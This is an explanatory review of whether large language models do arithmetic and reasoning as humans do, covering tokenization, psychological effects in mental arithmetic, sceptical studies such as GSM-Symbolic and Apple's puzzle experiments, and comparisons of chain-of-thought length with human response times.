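# Do large language models reason with numbers as people do? The positions, the evidence, and how to test what a model computes

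## What it would mean to reason with numbers like a person

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers adjust billions of internal settings until the program predicts well how existing text continues, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody writes a rule for addition into it, yet such models add, solve word problems and prove theorems. Researchers disagree about how the models do this, and often ask whether they reason with numbers as people do. Answering that question requires knowing how a model gets from digits to a result and how people do, and the human side is less settled than one might expect.

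### From digits to an answer

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits, and model families split numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models give each digit its own token, whereas newer versions of Meta's Llama and OpenAI's latest open models have a single token for every number of up to three digits.

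How a model splits numbers into tokens changes how it has to do arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) works through the prompt "347 + 231 =". Llama 3 receives four tokens and has to produce 578 as one token, so it must finish the whole sum before it writes anything. Google's Gemma 2 receives eight tokens and writes 5, then 7, then 8, so it can leave part of the work for the later digits. But writing the digits from left to right makes carrying difficult. In 38 + 26 = 64, the model has to account for the 1 carried from the units before it writes the 6.

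The model's network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called the token's hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer changes the hidden state, partly by using information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, but never later ones. After the last layer, the network uses the latest token's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. One run through all the layers is called a pass, and every pass goes through the same layers, whether the next token is the answer to 2 + 2 or to 7 × 86.

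Solving "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" requires an intermediate value, B = 5, to reach the answer, 6. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) uses a family of generated problems that includes this one to study when a model works out each value. Every number has a single digit, so each is one token for both Qwen and Llama. The equations are deliberately in an awkward order. When the model reads "A = 1 + B", it has not yet reached the equation for B, so the hidden states it forms there cannot contain the value of A. A person would read on, work out B and go back. The model cannot revise those earlier hidden states, although later tokens can still draw on them.

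If the model has to reply "6" at once, which is called a direct answer, it must do both additions in its hidden states, if it does them at all. It can also write its steps first, in a chain of thought: "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6". The model runs another pass for each token it writes, so once it has written "B = 5", later passes can take the 5 from the text. Quanta Magazine's essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) traces the technique to 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just told them to think step by step. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, do this unprompted because developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

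### How people calculate

Adults use several kinds of knowledge in arithmetic. Goettfried and Zamarian (2025), in *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a review of eye-tracking research, distinguish recalled facts (2 × 3 is 6), procedures (for 36 × 58, say) and an understanding of the principles behind both. Even for an easy problem such as 5 + 7, *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* explains, a person may recall 12, split the problem (5 + 5 is 10, and 2 more is 12) or count up seven from 5. A person who splits the problem must remember the interim 10, and one who counts must track the steps so far, while recall needs no such storage. In the *Give or Take* experiment, adults reported recalling the answers to about 63% of additions, counting for 24% and transforming the problem for 10%.

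Those are people's own reports, and the timing of their answers is harder to interpret. Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017), in *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, describe a classic result from the psychologists Groen and Parkman, who found that first graders took about 410 milliseconds longer on single-digit additions for each unit of the smaller number. This is the pattern expected if children start at the larger number and count up, so that 3 + 5 begins at 5 and takes three steps. Adults took only about 20 milliseconds longer per unit, which seemed too fast for counting, so Groen and Parkman proposed that adults retrieve the answer from memory.

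Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, argue instead that adults may still count through small sums, but so fast after years of practice that they don't notice. The finger-tracking experiment is also hard to explain by recall alone. Thirty adults pointed to the results of single-digit sums on a number line. Their fingers first moved toward the larger number and then turned toward the result, and they turned later when the smaller number was bigger. Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues infer that people move in steps along an internal number line, though pointing at a line may well encourage people to think along one. Anyone who says that a model adds 4 + 3 as an adult does is comparing it with a procedure that psychologists still argue about.

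The procedure is clearer for longer sums, because schools teach people to add column by column from the right. In 38 + 26, the units make 14, so a person writes 4 and carries 1, and the tens make 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

### The regularities psychologists measure

Psychologists can't observe mental procedures directly, so they look at which problems take people longer and which ones people get wrong. People tend to be slower and make more errors when the numbers are larger. This is called the problem-size effect, and the 410 and 20 milliseconds above are measurements of it.

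The carry effect is that people take longer and make more errors on sums that need a carry. The review *Word problems* gives the example of 14 + 9, which is harder for people than 11 + 12, although both make 23. In *Categorical and continuous*, Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010) found that times over 96 problems rose by about 44 milliseconds for each unit in the sum of the final digits. After they allowed for this, the presence of a carry explained no significant further variation in times. Because the two measures are closely correlated, Klein and colleagues conclude that both play a role. A model whose errors jumped when the final digits summed to ten, and stayed level above that, would have a carry effect, but a different one from people's.

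Three more effects come from an even simpler task, in which people say which of two numbers is larger. They are quicker and more accurate when the numbers lie far apart, so 1 against 9 is easier than 5 against 6 (the distance effect). At equal distance they do better with small numbers, so 1 against 2 is easier than 8 against 9 (the size effect). Both would follow if difficulty depended only on the ratio of the two numbers (the ratio effect). Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, give the usual formula, in which *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the data:

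difficulty = *a* × log(larger ÷ (larger − smaller)) + *b*

With *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and natural logarithms, the difficulty is 0.12 for 1 against 9, 0.69 for 1 against 2, 1.79 for 5 against 6 and 2.20 for 8 against 9.

The standard explanation is that people represent each number as a blurred position on a mental number line and confuse numbers whose blurs overlap. In many accounts the line is also compressed, with small numbers far apart and large ones crowded together. Young children show a similar pattern when they place numbers on a drawn line. *Decision Dynamics in Early Numerical Estimation* describes how, when asked to mark 4 on a line from 0 to 10, they tend to put it near 7, while older children and adults put it about where it belongs.

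Krajcsi and Kojouharova propose a rival explanation for written numerals that doesn't require a number line. In their account, small numbers are easier to compare (the size effect) because people encounter them more often. Numbers that are far apart are easier to compare (the distance effect) because each number has its own associations with "large" and "small". In comparisons among the digits 1 to 9, for example, 9 is always the larger number, while 8 is larger 87.5% of the time and 7 is larger 75% of the time. Together, these two influences produce almost the same pattern as the ratio effect. Earlier experiments that changed these statistics without changing the numbers' values support the rival account. When researchers altered how often newly invented number symbols appeared, the size effect changed with the frequencies. When they left some numbers out of a session, the distance effect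 followed the associations. Small numbers are also more common in the text a language model learns from, so it could acquire a similar pattern without anything resembling a number line.

The number line is one part of the triple-code model, a larger theory that Stanislas Dehaene first proposed in 1992. As *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy* summarises it, people hold numbers in three formats. They use a visual code for digits to read and write numbers and do multi-digit calculations, and a verbal code to count and recall memorised facts such as the multiplication tables. They use the magnitude code, which is the number line, to compare and estimate. According to the theory, each code has its own brain region or regions, and a calculation draws on several of these regions.

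Recordings from inside the skull give some idea of the order in which brain areas become active during arithmetic. Kalinova, Kerkova and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal order of activations and interactions during arithmetic calculations*, showed 20 epilepsy patients problems such as 8 − 3 + 2 one symbol at a time. After the first number, activity peaked in visual areas and then in parietal ones, toward the back of the head. After the second and third numbers, when there was something to calculate, frontal areas peaked later. The patients were slower and less accurate when the running total went past ten. The recordings show where and when the brain is active, but not whether a particular patient is holding a 5 in mind at a particular moment, which is the kind of thing researchers try to establish about models.

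### Three senses of "human-like"

Against this background, the claim that a model handles numbers in a human-like way can mean three different things.

Reasoning with numbers like a person can mean making the same errors people make. People who forget the carry in 38 + 26 get 54. A model that is human-like in this sense fails on the same problems as people, and answers 54 more often than, say, 71.

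Reasoning with numbers like a person can mean that the problems people take longer to solve also take the model more effort. It is not obvious how to measure that effort, because every forward pass runs through the same layers. When a model writes out its steps, the length of its chain of thought is a natural measure. When it answers directly, researchers need a substitute. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), for example, uses the similarity between the hidden states of two numbers in place of reaction time. This is a reasonable proxy if easily confused numbers take longer to compare, but it measures representations, so effort has to be inferred.

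Reasoning with numbers like a person can also mean using the same procedure and representations. In this sense, the model recalls, counts or carries where a person would, and represents numbers in a similar form. This is the most demanding sense, and answers and timings alone rarely show whether a model meets it.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A ten-line program that adds column by column from the right follows the school procedure exactly, but it never drops a carry, and carrying does not noticeably slow it down. A language model that dropped carries as often as a hurried student, yet always answered in a single pass, would match the student's errors but not the student's effort. The two explanations of number comparison assume quite different representations but predict nearly the same effort, so psychologists had to change what people were exposed to in order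 to tell them apart. With a model, researchers can read or alter the hidden states directly. They must also choose which people to compare the model with, since a model that matched first graders' counting would not match the recall that most adults report.

### What the dispute is about

As of late 2026, AI systems clearly do serious mathematics. In September an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude, in 17 million lines of code that independent mathematicians checked by computer. People still dispute how models get such results, and how far we can rely on the models when no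 proof-checker has verified the answer.

Researchers hold three main positions, the first two of which are described in a Quanta Magazine essay. Some, such as Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, think that language models have built-in limits and work mostly by "approximate retrieval" of patterns from their training text. Others, such as Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, think that a model works through a problem much as people do, "reasoning like a human would". A third group thinks that models do compute, but by methods unlike ours. They can cite *Convergent Evolution* (2026), in which models represented numbers in a form that gives their remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10.

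## The case that language models have built-in limits on reasoning

Sceptics such as Kambhampati accept that language models solve hard problems, but doubt that the models reason their way to the answers. They make three claims. The first is that models cannot learn general procedures, such as a way of multiplying that works for numbers of any length. The second is that a model's skill is fragile, so a model that answers a question correctly may fail when a name or number is changed or a clause is added. The third is that even the right answers come from "approximate retrieval" of patterns in the training text. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. For example, a careless student may make mistakes when a question is changed but still calculate the answers, and a system that retrieves from a large enough store of patterns might seldom make such mistakes.

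### Can a model learn long multiplication?

Someone who can multiply three-digit numbers on paper can multiply five-digit numbers by the same method. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models for this ability. ChatGPT correctly multiplied 55% of pairs of three-digit numbers, and GPT-4 59%.

To test whether these models had simply seen too little multiplication, the team trained an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with their answers. It became nearly perfect on new questions of the kinds it had practised, but its accuracy fell sharply on more complex ones. The team then trained GPT-3 on the written steps of long multiplication as well as the answers. It was again almost perfect within the practised range and failed completely outside it. Networks occasionally start to generalise long after their scores on familiar problems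 have levelled off, which researchers call grokking, so the team kept training. Accuracy on the harder problems did not improve, even after runs that cost $50,000 without written steps and $40,000 with them.

GPT-3 had learned some shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so any number ending in 7 times any number ending in 9 ends in 3. The first digit of the product is also fairly easy to guess from the first digits of the factors. A model that picks up these patterns gets the first and last digits right without calculating the ones in between.

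Dziri and colleagues also broke each problem into its intermediate results (single-digit products, carries, partial sums) and looked for the same chains of partial results in the training data. These chains appeared significantly more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They read this as a sign of pattern matching. The result is suggestive, but someone learning a real procedure would also do better on the parts they had practised most.

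Another of their findings is harder to explain if the model uses the school method. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from that model's training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one mistake in the written steps. The model can't have obtained those answers by following its own steps faithfully. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it had memorised question-answer pairs from its original training text. That seems doubtful for products like 4,821 × 37, since most of them are unlikely to have appeared often. The model may instead have worked out part of the product in its hidden states, which the team had no access to.

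Outsiders don't know exactly what text a commercial model was trained on, so they can't be sure that a problem is new to it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this uncertainty by training models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, where the experimenters control every example. They then varied the task, the length of the reasoning and the format of the question. The paper calls this kind of reasoning "a brittle mirage" because chains of thought worked on problems like those in the training data but broke down on problems unlike them.

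This is a clean test of what such networks do with narrow training. It is weaker evidence about a model trained on a large part of the internet, for which far fewer questions are unfamiliar. Broader training may only move the boundary outward, as a sceptic can argue, but neither experiment shows where the boundary lies for larger models or that no training method would remove it. Both show that a model can be trained on a great many examples of a procedure, including the written steps, without learning to apply it to problems of other sizes.

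### Small changes to a question

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 is no harder, but people rarely have a reason to do it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on both calculations, and it answered 33% of the first correctly and none of the second. For an input of 328, it correctly gave 622.4 with the Celsius formula, but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 with the other. When the team chose inputs for each formula so that the correct answers were the same, GPT-4 scored 44% with the Celsius formula and zero with the other.

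The same thing happened outside arithmetic. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences when a cipher shifted each letter by one place and 76% when it shifted them by three, as Julius Caesar's did, but only 2% when it shifted them by two. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which people mention far less often. It sorted 82% of number lists correctly into ascending order and 80% into descending order, which people mention about equally often.

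McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from how developers train language models. A network that learns to predict internet text gets better at whatever is common there, and it tends to give probable answers even when probability should be irrelevant. For example, GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30, a much more common number in text. A solver with a general routine for "multiply, then add" would have handled both temperature-style formulas equally well, so GPT-4 evidently had no reliable routine of this kind in 2023. McCoy and colleagues did expect written steps to help with at least one task, joining the second letters of a list of words.

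Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested models that write out their steps. They started with GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems that developers had used for years to measure mathematical skill, so some models may have trained on the answers. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra clauses that require more work, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models: two small open ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

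| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason formally.

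The drop in the "new names and numbers" column has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the experiment with 20 of the open models. They pointed out that the 50 versions of a problem are not independent, because a hard template is hard in all its versions, so they used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Tested individually, only 8 of the 20 models then showed a drop too large to attribute to chance. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under another test that critics prefer.

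Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Once the analysis allowed for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight remaining models. When the models wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect. So part of what looked like a failure to reason was difficulty with larger numbers, which people also have (the problem-size effect).

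The re-evaluation also has limits. Its 100 templates are too few to detect a small drop reliably, so a drop that is not significant may still be real. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for the drop except patterns learned from the training data. They left out the closed models and the problems with irrelevant clauses.

The models' errors on problems with irrelevant clauses are the better evidence of fragility. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, a shopper buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The bill is $291, but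 o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause mostly did not help.

A person who assumes that every number in a school problem is there for a reason might make the kiwi mistake too, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give their problems to schoolchildren. The mistake with the shopping bill is harder to excuse. Still, compared with versions that had only new names and numbers, adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by 63 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, 32 for GPT-4o and 15 for o1-preview. Because the drop is so much smaller in the stronger models, this fragility looks more like a common fault of early language models than a fixed property of language models in general.

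### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, including several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers, returned to the claim about procedures, this time with reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) uses four puzzles that the researchers could enlarge step by step. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

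The models included DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose chains of thought the team could read. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size with up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked the moves. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither kind solved any of the large ones.

Two further results made the paper famous. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which accuracy collapsed they wrote shorter ones, even though they had used less than half of their token allowance. Accuracy also collapsed at about the same size whether or not the prompt included a method for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping that the model only had to carry out.

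Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection, which was plainly right, was that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. They dropped those cases in a revised version but noted that models mostly failed from three pairs upward, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

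Another objection was that the full answers were too long to write out. A move in Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens leave room for 12 or 13 disks. Some models broke off with a remark about not making the answer too long. But Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit, and infers that they cut their answers short rather than running out of tokens. The Apple team's data do not fit that explanation well, because the models failed early in their answers. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first failure typically came around move 40, and with ten disks, which take 1,023, it came within the first 100 or so.

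Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data, so writing one may be recall. Both sides have a point, because knowing a procedure and carrying it out by hand are different abilities. A programmer who can write such a program in a minute might well make a mistake listing the 1,023 moves for 10 disks, but neither paper compares the models with people.

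### How small errors add up

A small chance of error at each step greatly lowers the chance of solving a long puzzle. If a solver gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. Tower of Hanoi with *d* disks takes at least 2ᵈ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and roughly squares the probability of success.

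| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

The solver in the 99% column follows the right procedure throughout and is no more likely to make a mistake at move 1,000 than at move 1, even though its success rate appears to collapse when plotted against the number of disks. If its error rate per move fell from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, it would go from almost never solving ten disks to solving them nine times out of ten.

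The formula also assumes that mistakes are permanent. Dziri and colleagues give a more general version. Let *ε* be the chance of an error at each step, *c* the greatest chance of getting back on track after one, and *sₙ* the chance of being right after *n* steps. A solver is right at step *n* either because it was right before and made no error, or because it was wrong and recovered, so

*sₙ* ≤ (1 − *ε*) × *sₙ₋₁* + *c* × (1 − *sₙ₋₁*)

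As *n* grows, this upper limit on success approaches *c* ÷ (*c* + *ε*). If recovery is impossible (*c* = 0), that value is zero. If *ε* = 1% and *c* = 9%, it is 90%. Dziri and colleagues argue that *c* is tiny, because in their tasks a wrong intermediate result leads to the right answer only by luck. This assumption is reasonable for a model that writes each step once and never goes back. A reasoning model that checks its work could have a much larger *c*, and then the argument that failure is inevitable would no longer hold.

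Compounding errors account for some of what Shojaee and colleagues saw. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to getting about 99.3% of moves right. At that accuracy per move, it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, or less than one in every 25 attempts on average, so compounding errors are enough to explain its collapse at nine disks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, must have made errors on a larger share of its moves as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle grew. It solved five-disk puzzles almost perfectly. If that means 95% of the time, it got about 99.8% of moves right, and at that rate it should have solved about two-thirds of eight-disk puzzles. In fact, almost all the eight-disk solutions in its chains of thought were wrong. It also failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, which a solver that gets 99% of moves right would finish about 90% of the time, so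 the difficulty there must lie in finding the right moves. The Apple team suggests that River Crossing puzzles of this size are rare on the web. Lawsen explains such contrasts by saying that each move in Tower of Hanoi follows almost automatically, while other puzzles require search.

A collapse in accuracy shows that a particular model, with a particular prompt and token allowance, doesn't carry out the procedure reliably at that length. This matters to anyone who relies on the model. Tal Linzen of New York University told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not one calls that reasoning. But a collapse on its own doesn't show that the model lacks the procedure, or that better models will fail at the same point. To show that, one would have to find that the threshold stays the same across generations of models, or identify a cause that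 training can't remove. Theorists have proved some limits on what a network with a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass, but letting the model write out intermediate steps can relax them.

### Do newer models still collapse?

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong", that they came from a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models, and that models "starting with GPT-5.5" no longer have the problem. Bubeck, whose employer makes GPT-5.5, gave no figures and said only that it would be interesting to revisit the results.

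The 2026 tests on puzzles like Apple's used slightly older models, and their results are mixed. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine kinds of puzzle to models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. They report that accuracy was high on easy versions but dropped abruptly on harder ones, often by more than 50%, and that longer chains of thought did not reliably help.

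The researchers argue that the abrupt drop in accuracy is evidence against real reasoning, because a model that followed an algorithm would get worse gradually. But their own formula for Tower of Hanoi, *pⁿ*, produces a sudden drop even in a solver that follows the algorithm and makes rare, random errors. They also define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, and every falling curve has such a point. Their tests show that these models still fail when a puzzle is large enough, but don't establish the cause.

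*The Illusion of Thinking* also found that chains of thought shrink near the collapse. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a study of Blocks World, suggests that this is not a general feature of reasoning models. Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded at the puzzle, and its hidden chain of thought grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, as measured in tokens. Summaries of its reasoning describe listing the blocks in the way of each goal block and dealing with them one by one. The researchers infer that the model was running a step-by-step algorithm. The token counts support this better than the summaries do, since a summary may not match what the model computed.

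Finding the cause of a collapse requires experiments that separate the possible sources of error. *LEAD* (2026) puts the solution method for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt and requires the model to write both the next move and the resulting position. This distinguishes choosing a wrong move from choosing the right move but writing the wrong position after it. In one condition the model sees the whole history, while in another it starts afresh at each step with only the current position. If the model does much better in the second condition, difficulty with single steps did not cause the collapse.

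Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, use another way to spare the model from tracking the disks, by connecting it to a program that does so. If the model's performance still collapses with that help, losing track of the position can't fully explain the collapse.

### Approximate retrieval

The claim about retrieval is the broadest of the three and the hardest to test. Quanta Magazine reports Kambhampati's view that a reasoning model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In this view, the chain of thought works like the words people mumble to jog their memory. It adds text to the model's context that makes a suitable answer more probable, and that text need not describe any real steps.

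Kambhampati explains the rapid progress in mathematics and programming in the same way. Computers can check results in these fields, so developers can reward models for steps that lead to a correct result. The model then only has to learn what such steps look like and put together something plausible. Kambhampati uses the term "inference horizon" for the number of steps that a model's training allows it to follow, and thinks that Apple's puzzles exceeded it. Newer models seem to have longer horizons, though the gains are uneven, and in most cases they have probably still not learned the underlying algorithm.

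This account fits much of the evidence. It explains why GPT-4 could convert temperatures but could not apply an equally simple formula, and why GPT-3 did better on products whose parts it had seen in training. It also fits experiments in which models did just as well with irrelevant written steps as with correct ones.

The term "approximate retrieval" is ambiguous. If it means finding a similar problem in memory and adapting its answer, it cannot explain a correct product of two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, and it fits poorly with a proof that settles a famous open problem. If it also includes choosing learned steps and combining them in new ways, it describes much of what a mathematics student does. A person doing long multiplication, for example, recalls that 7 × 8 is 56 and follows a rule for writing the 6 and carrying the 5, so retrieval and calculation are parts of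 the same procedure.

Both accounts allow for a mixture of right and wrong answers, so the answers alone can't show which account is correct. The accounts differ on the intermediate steps. Given "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", a model that computes A step by step should have a 5 somewhere in its hidden states before it produces the 6, whereas a model that retrieves an answer from similar-looking problems need not.

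## The case that models handle numbers in a human-like way

Bubeck believes that models work through problems much as people do. If so, problems that take people longer should also take models more work. This is easy to check in reasoning models because they write out their chains of thought. The best evidence for the human-like view is about effort. The evidence about errors is older and more mixed, and the evidence about how models represent the size of numbers is only indirectly relevant to how they calculate.

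### Response times and token counts

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same problems. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in each model's chain of thought. They didn't time the models because, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*, that would have measured the hardware more than the model.

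Two of the seven kinds of problem were arithmetic, one in digits and one in words. The others were syllogisms, judgements of whether statements are consistent, relational reasoning (if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cy, who is tallest?), judgements about causes in everyday stories, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, later reused all of these except ARC. The table gives their figures, with accuracy in percent.

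| Task | Problems | People | People's accuracy | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | 60 | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 | 84.6 | 100.0 |
| Consistency of statements | 20 | 84 | 83.9 | 100.0 |
| Relational reasoning | 84 | 310 | 72.1 | 94.2 |
| Everyday causes | 144 | 58 | 81.6 | 88.9 |

De Varda and colleagues report two correlations between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and people's response times. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear trend.

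Within individual tasks, such as the 84 sums in digits, the correlation between the time people needed for each problem and the number of tokens the model wrote for it averaged 0.57. Squaring 0.57 gives 0.32, so within a typical task the token counts account for about a third of the variation in people's times.

The correlation across tasks was 0.97, but it rests on only seven points, because each task contributes just its average time and average token count. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both. The correlation could be just as high if the model's token counts for individual sums were unrelated to how hard people found them. The correlation within the arithmetic tasks therefore matters much more for whether models handle numbers as people do.

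Both correlations concern relative effort. De Varda and Fedorenko, who led the research, told MIT News that the match does not mean the models are recreating human intelligence, and that they still want to know whether models represent information as the brain does.

### Do longer chains of thought mean more effort?

Three critical letters to the journal followed, each with a reply from de Varda's team. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied the length of the chain of thought that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed it. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. On a set of 12 sums, the model wrote about as many tokens for two-digit numbers as for single-digit ones, although people took longer on the two-digit sums.

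Hu and Wang (2026) argue in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that if the model's tokens were like a person's thinking time, cutting them should have made its answers worse, and the two-digit sums should have taken many more tokens. They suggest that reasoning models learn from data in which harder problems come with longer demonstrations, and reproduce that pattern. They also object that models write long chains of thought even for "2 + 2". *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes this familiar fault in reasoning models that write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, with little gain in accuracy.

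Vankov and colleagues have good reason to prefer interventions. They mention Centaur, a language model that its developers presented as a model of human cognition. When tested, it repeated 256 digits from memory without a mistake, while most people manage about seven.

The accuracy result shows that gpt-oss-120b can solve most of these problems without written steps. The length of the chain may still depend on difficulty, since someone who can do both 7 + 5 and 38 + 26 mentally will still write more for the second if asked to show the working. But the result weakens the comparison with human response times, because a person's thinking time is presumably needed for the answer, and most of these tokens were not. Any work the answer did require must then have happened in the hidden states, which a token count doesn't measure.

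The other two letters, both summarised by Hu and Wang, are about what one may infer from a correlation. Yueqing Hu, also the first author of that paper, argued, much as Kambhampati does, that a chain of thought may be scaffolding for the text that follows rather than a record of the computation. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave in correlated ways without sharing a mechanism, and compared them to a bird and a car. Both take longer to cover a longer distance, for instance, but the bird flies and the car rolls.

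De Varda's team largely accepted Dujmović's point about mechanisms. They defended the match at what cognitive scientists call the rational level, which concerns how a system allocates limited resources to a problem rather than the steps it takes. They replied to Hu that a chain of thought can measure how much work a problem takes without being a faithful report of the reasoning, just as people's spoken accounts of their own thinking needn't be accurate. They treated the long answer to "2 + 2" as a floor effect, because token counts rise with difficulty but start from a minimum that even a trivial problem requires. On this reading, no one in the exchange claims that models and people use the same procedure.

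### Four ways to make a sum harder

A correlation over 84 sums can't show which features make a sum demanding. Hu and Wang therefore compared easier and harder arithmetic problems in four ways: addition versus subtraction, sums without a carry versus sums with one, two numbers versus three, and one-digit versus two-digit numbers. They made each comparison for problems in digits and in words, and for two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model, giving 16 comparisons in all. They repeated all 16 at low, medium and high settings of "reasoning effort", an option meant to control how long the model thinks.

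People took longer on the harder version in every comparison, and the models wrote more tokens for it in 47 of 48 cases. The exception was the smaller model at high effort, which wrote almost exactly as many tokens for one-digit as for two-digit problems written in words.

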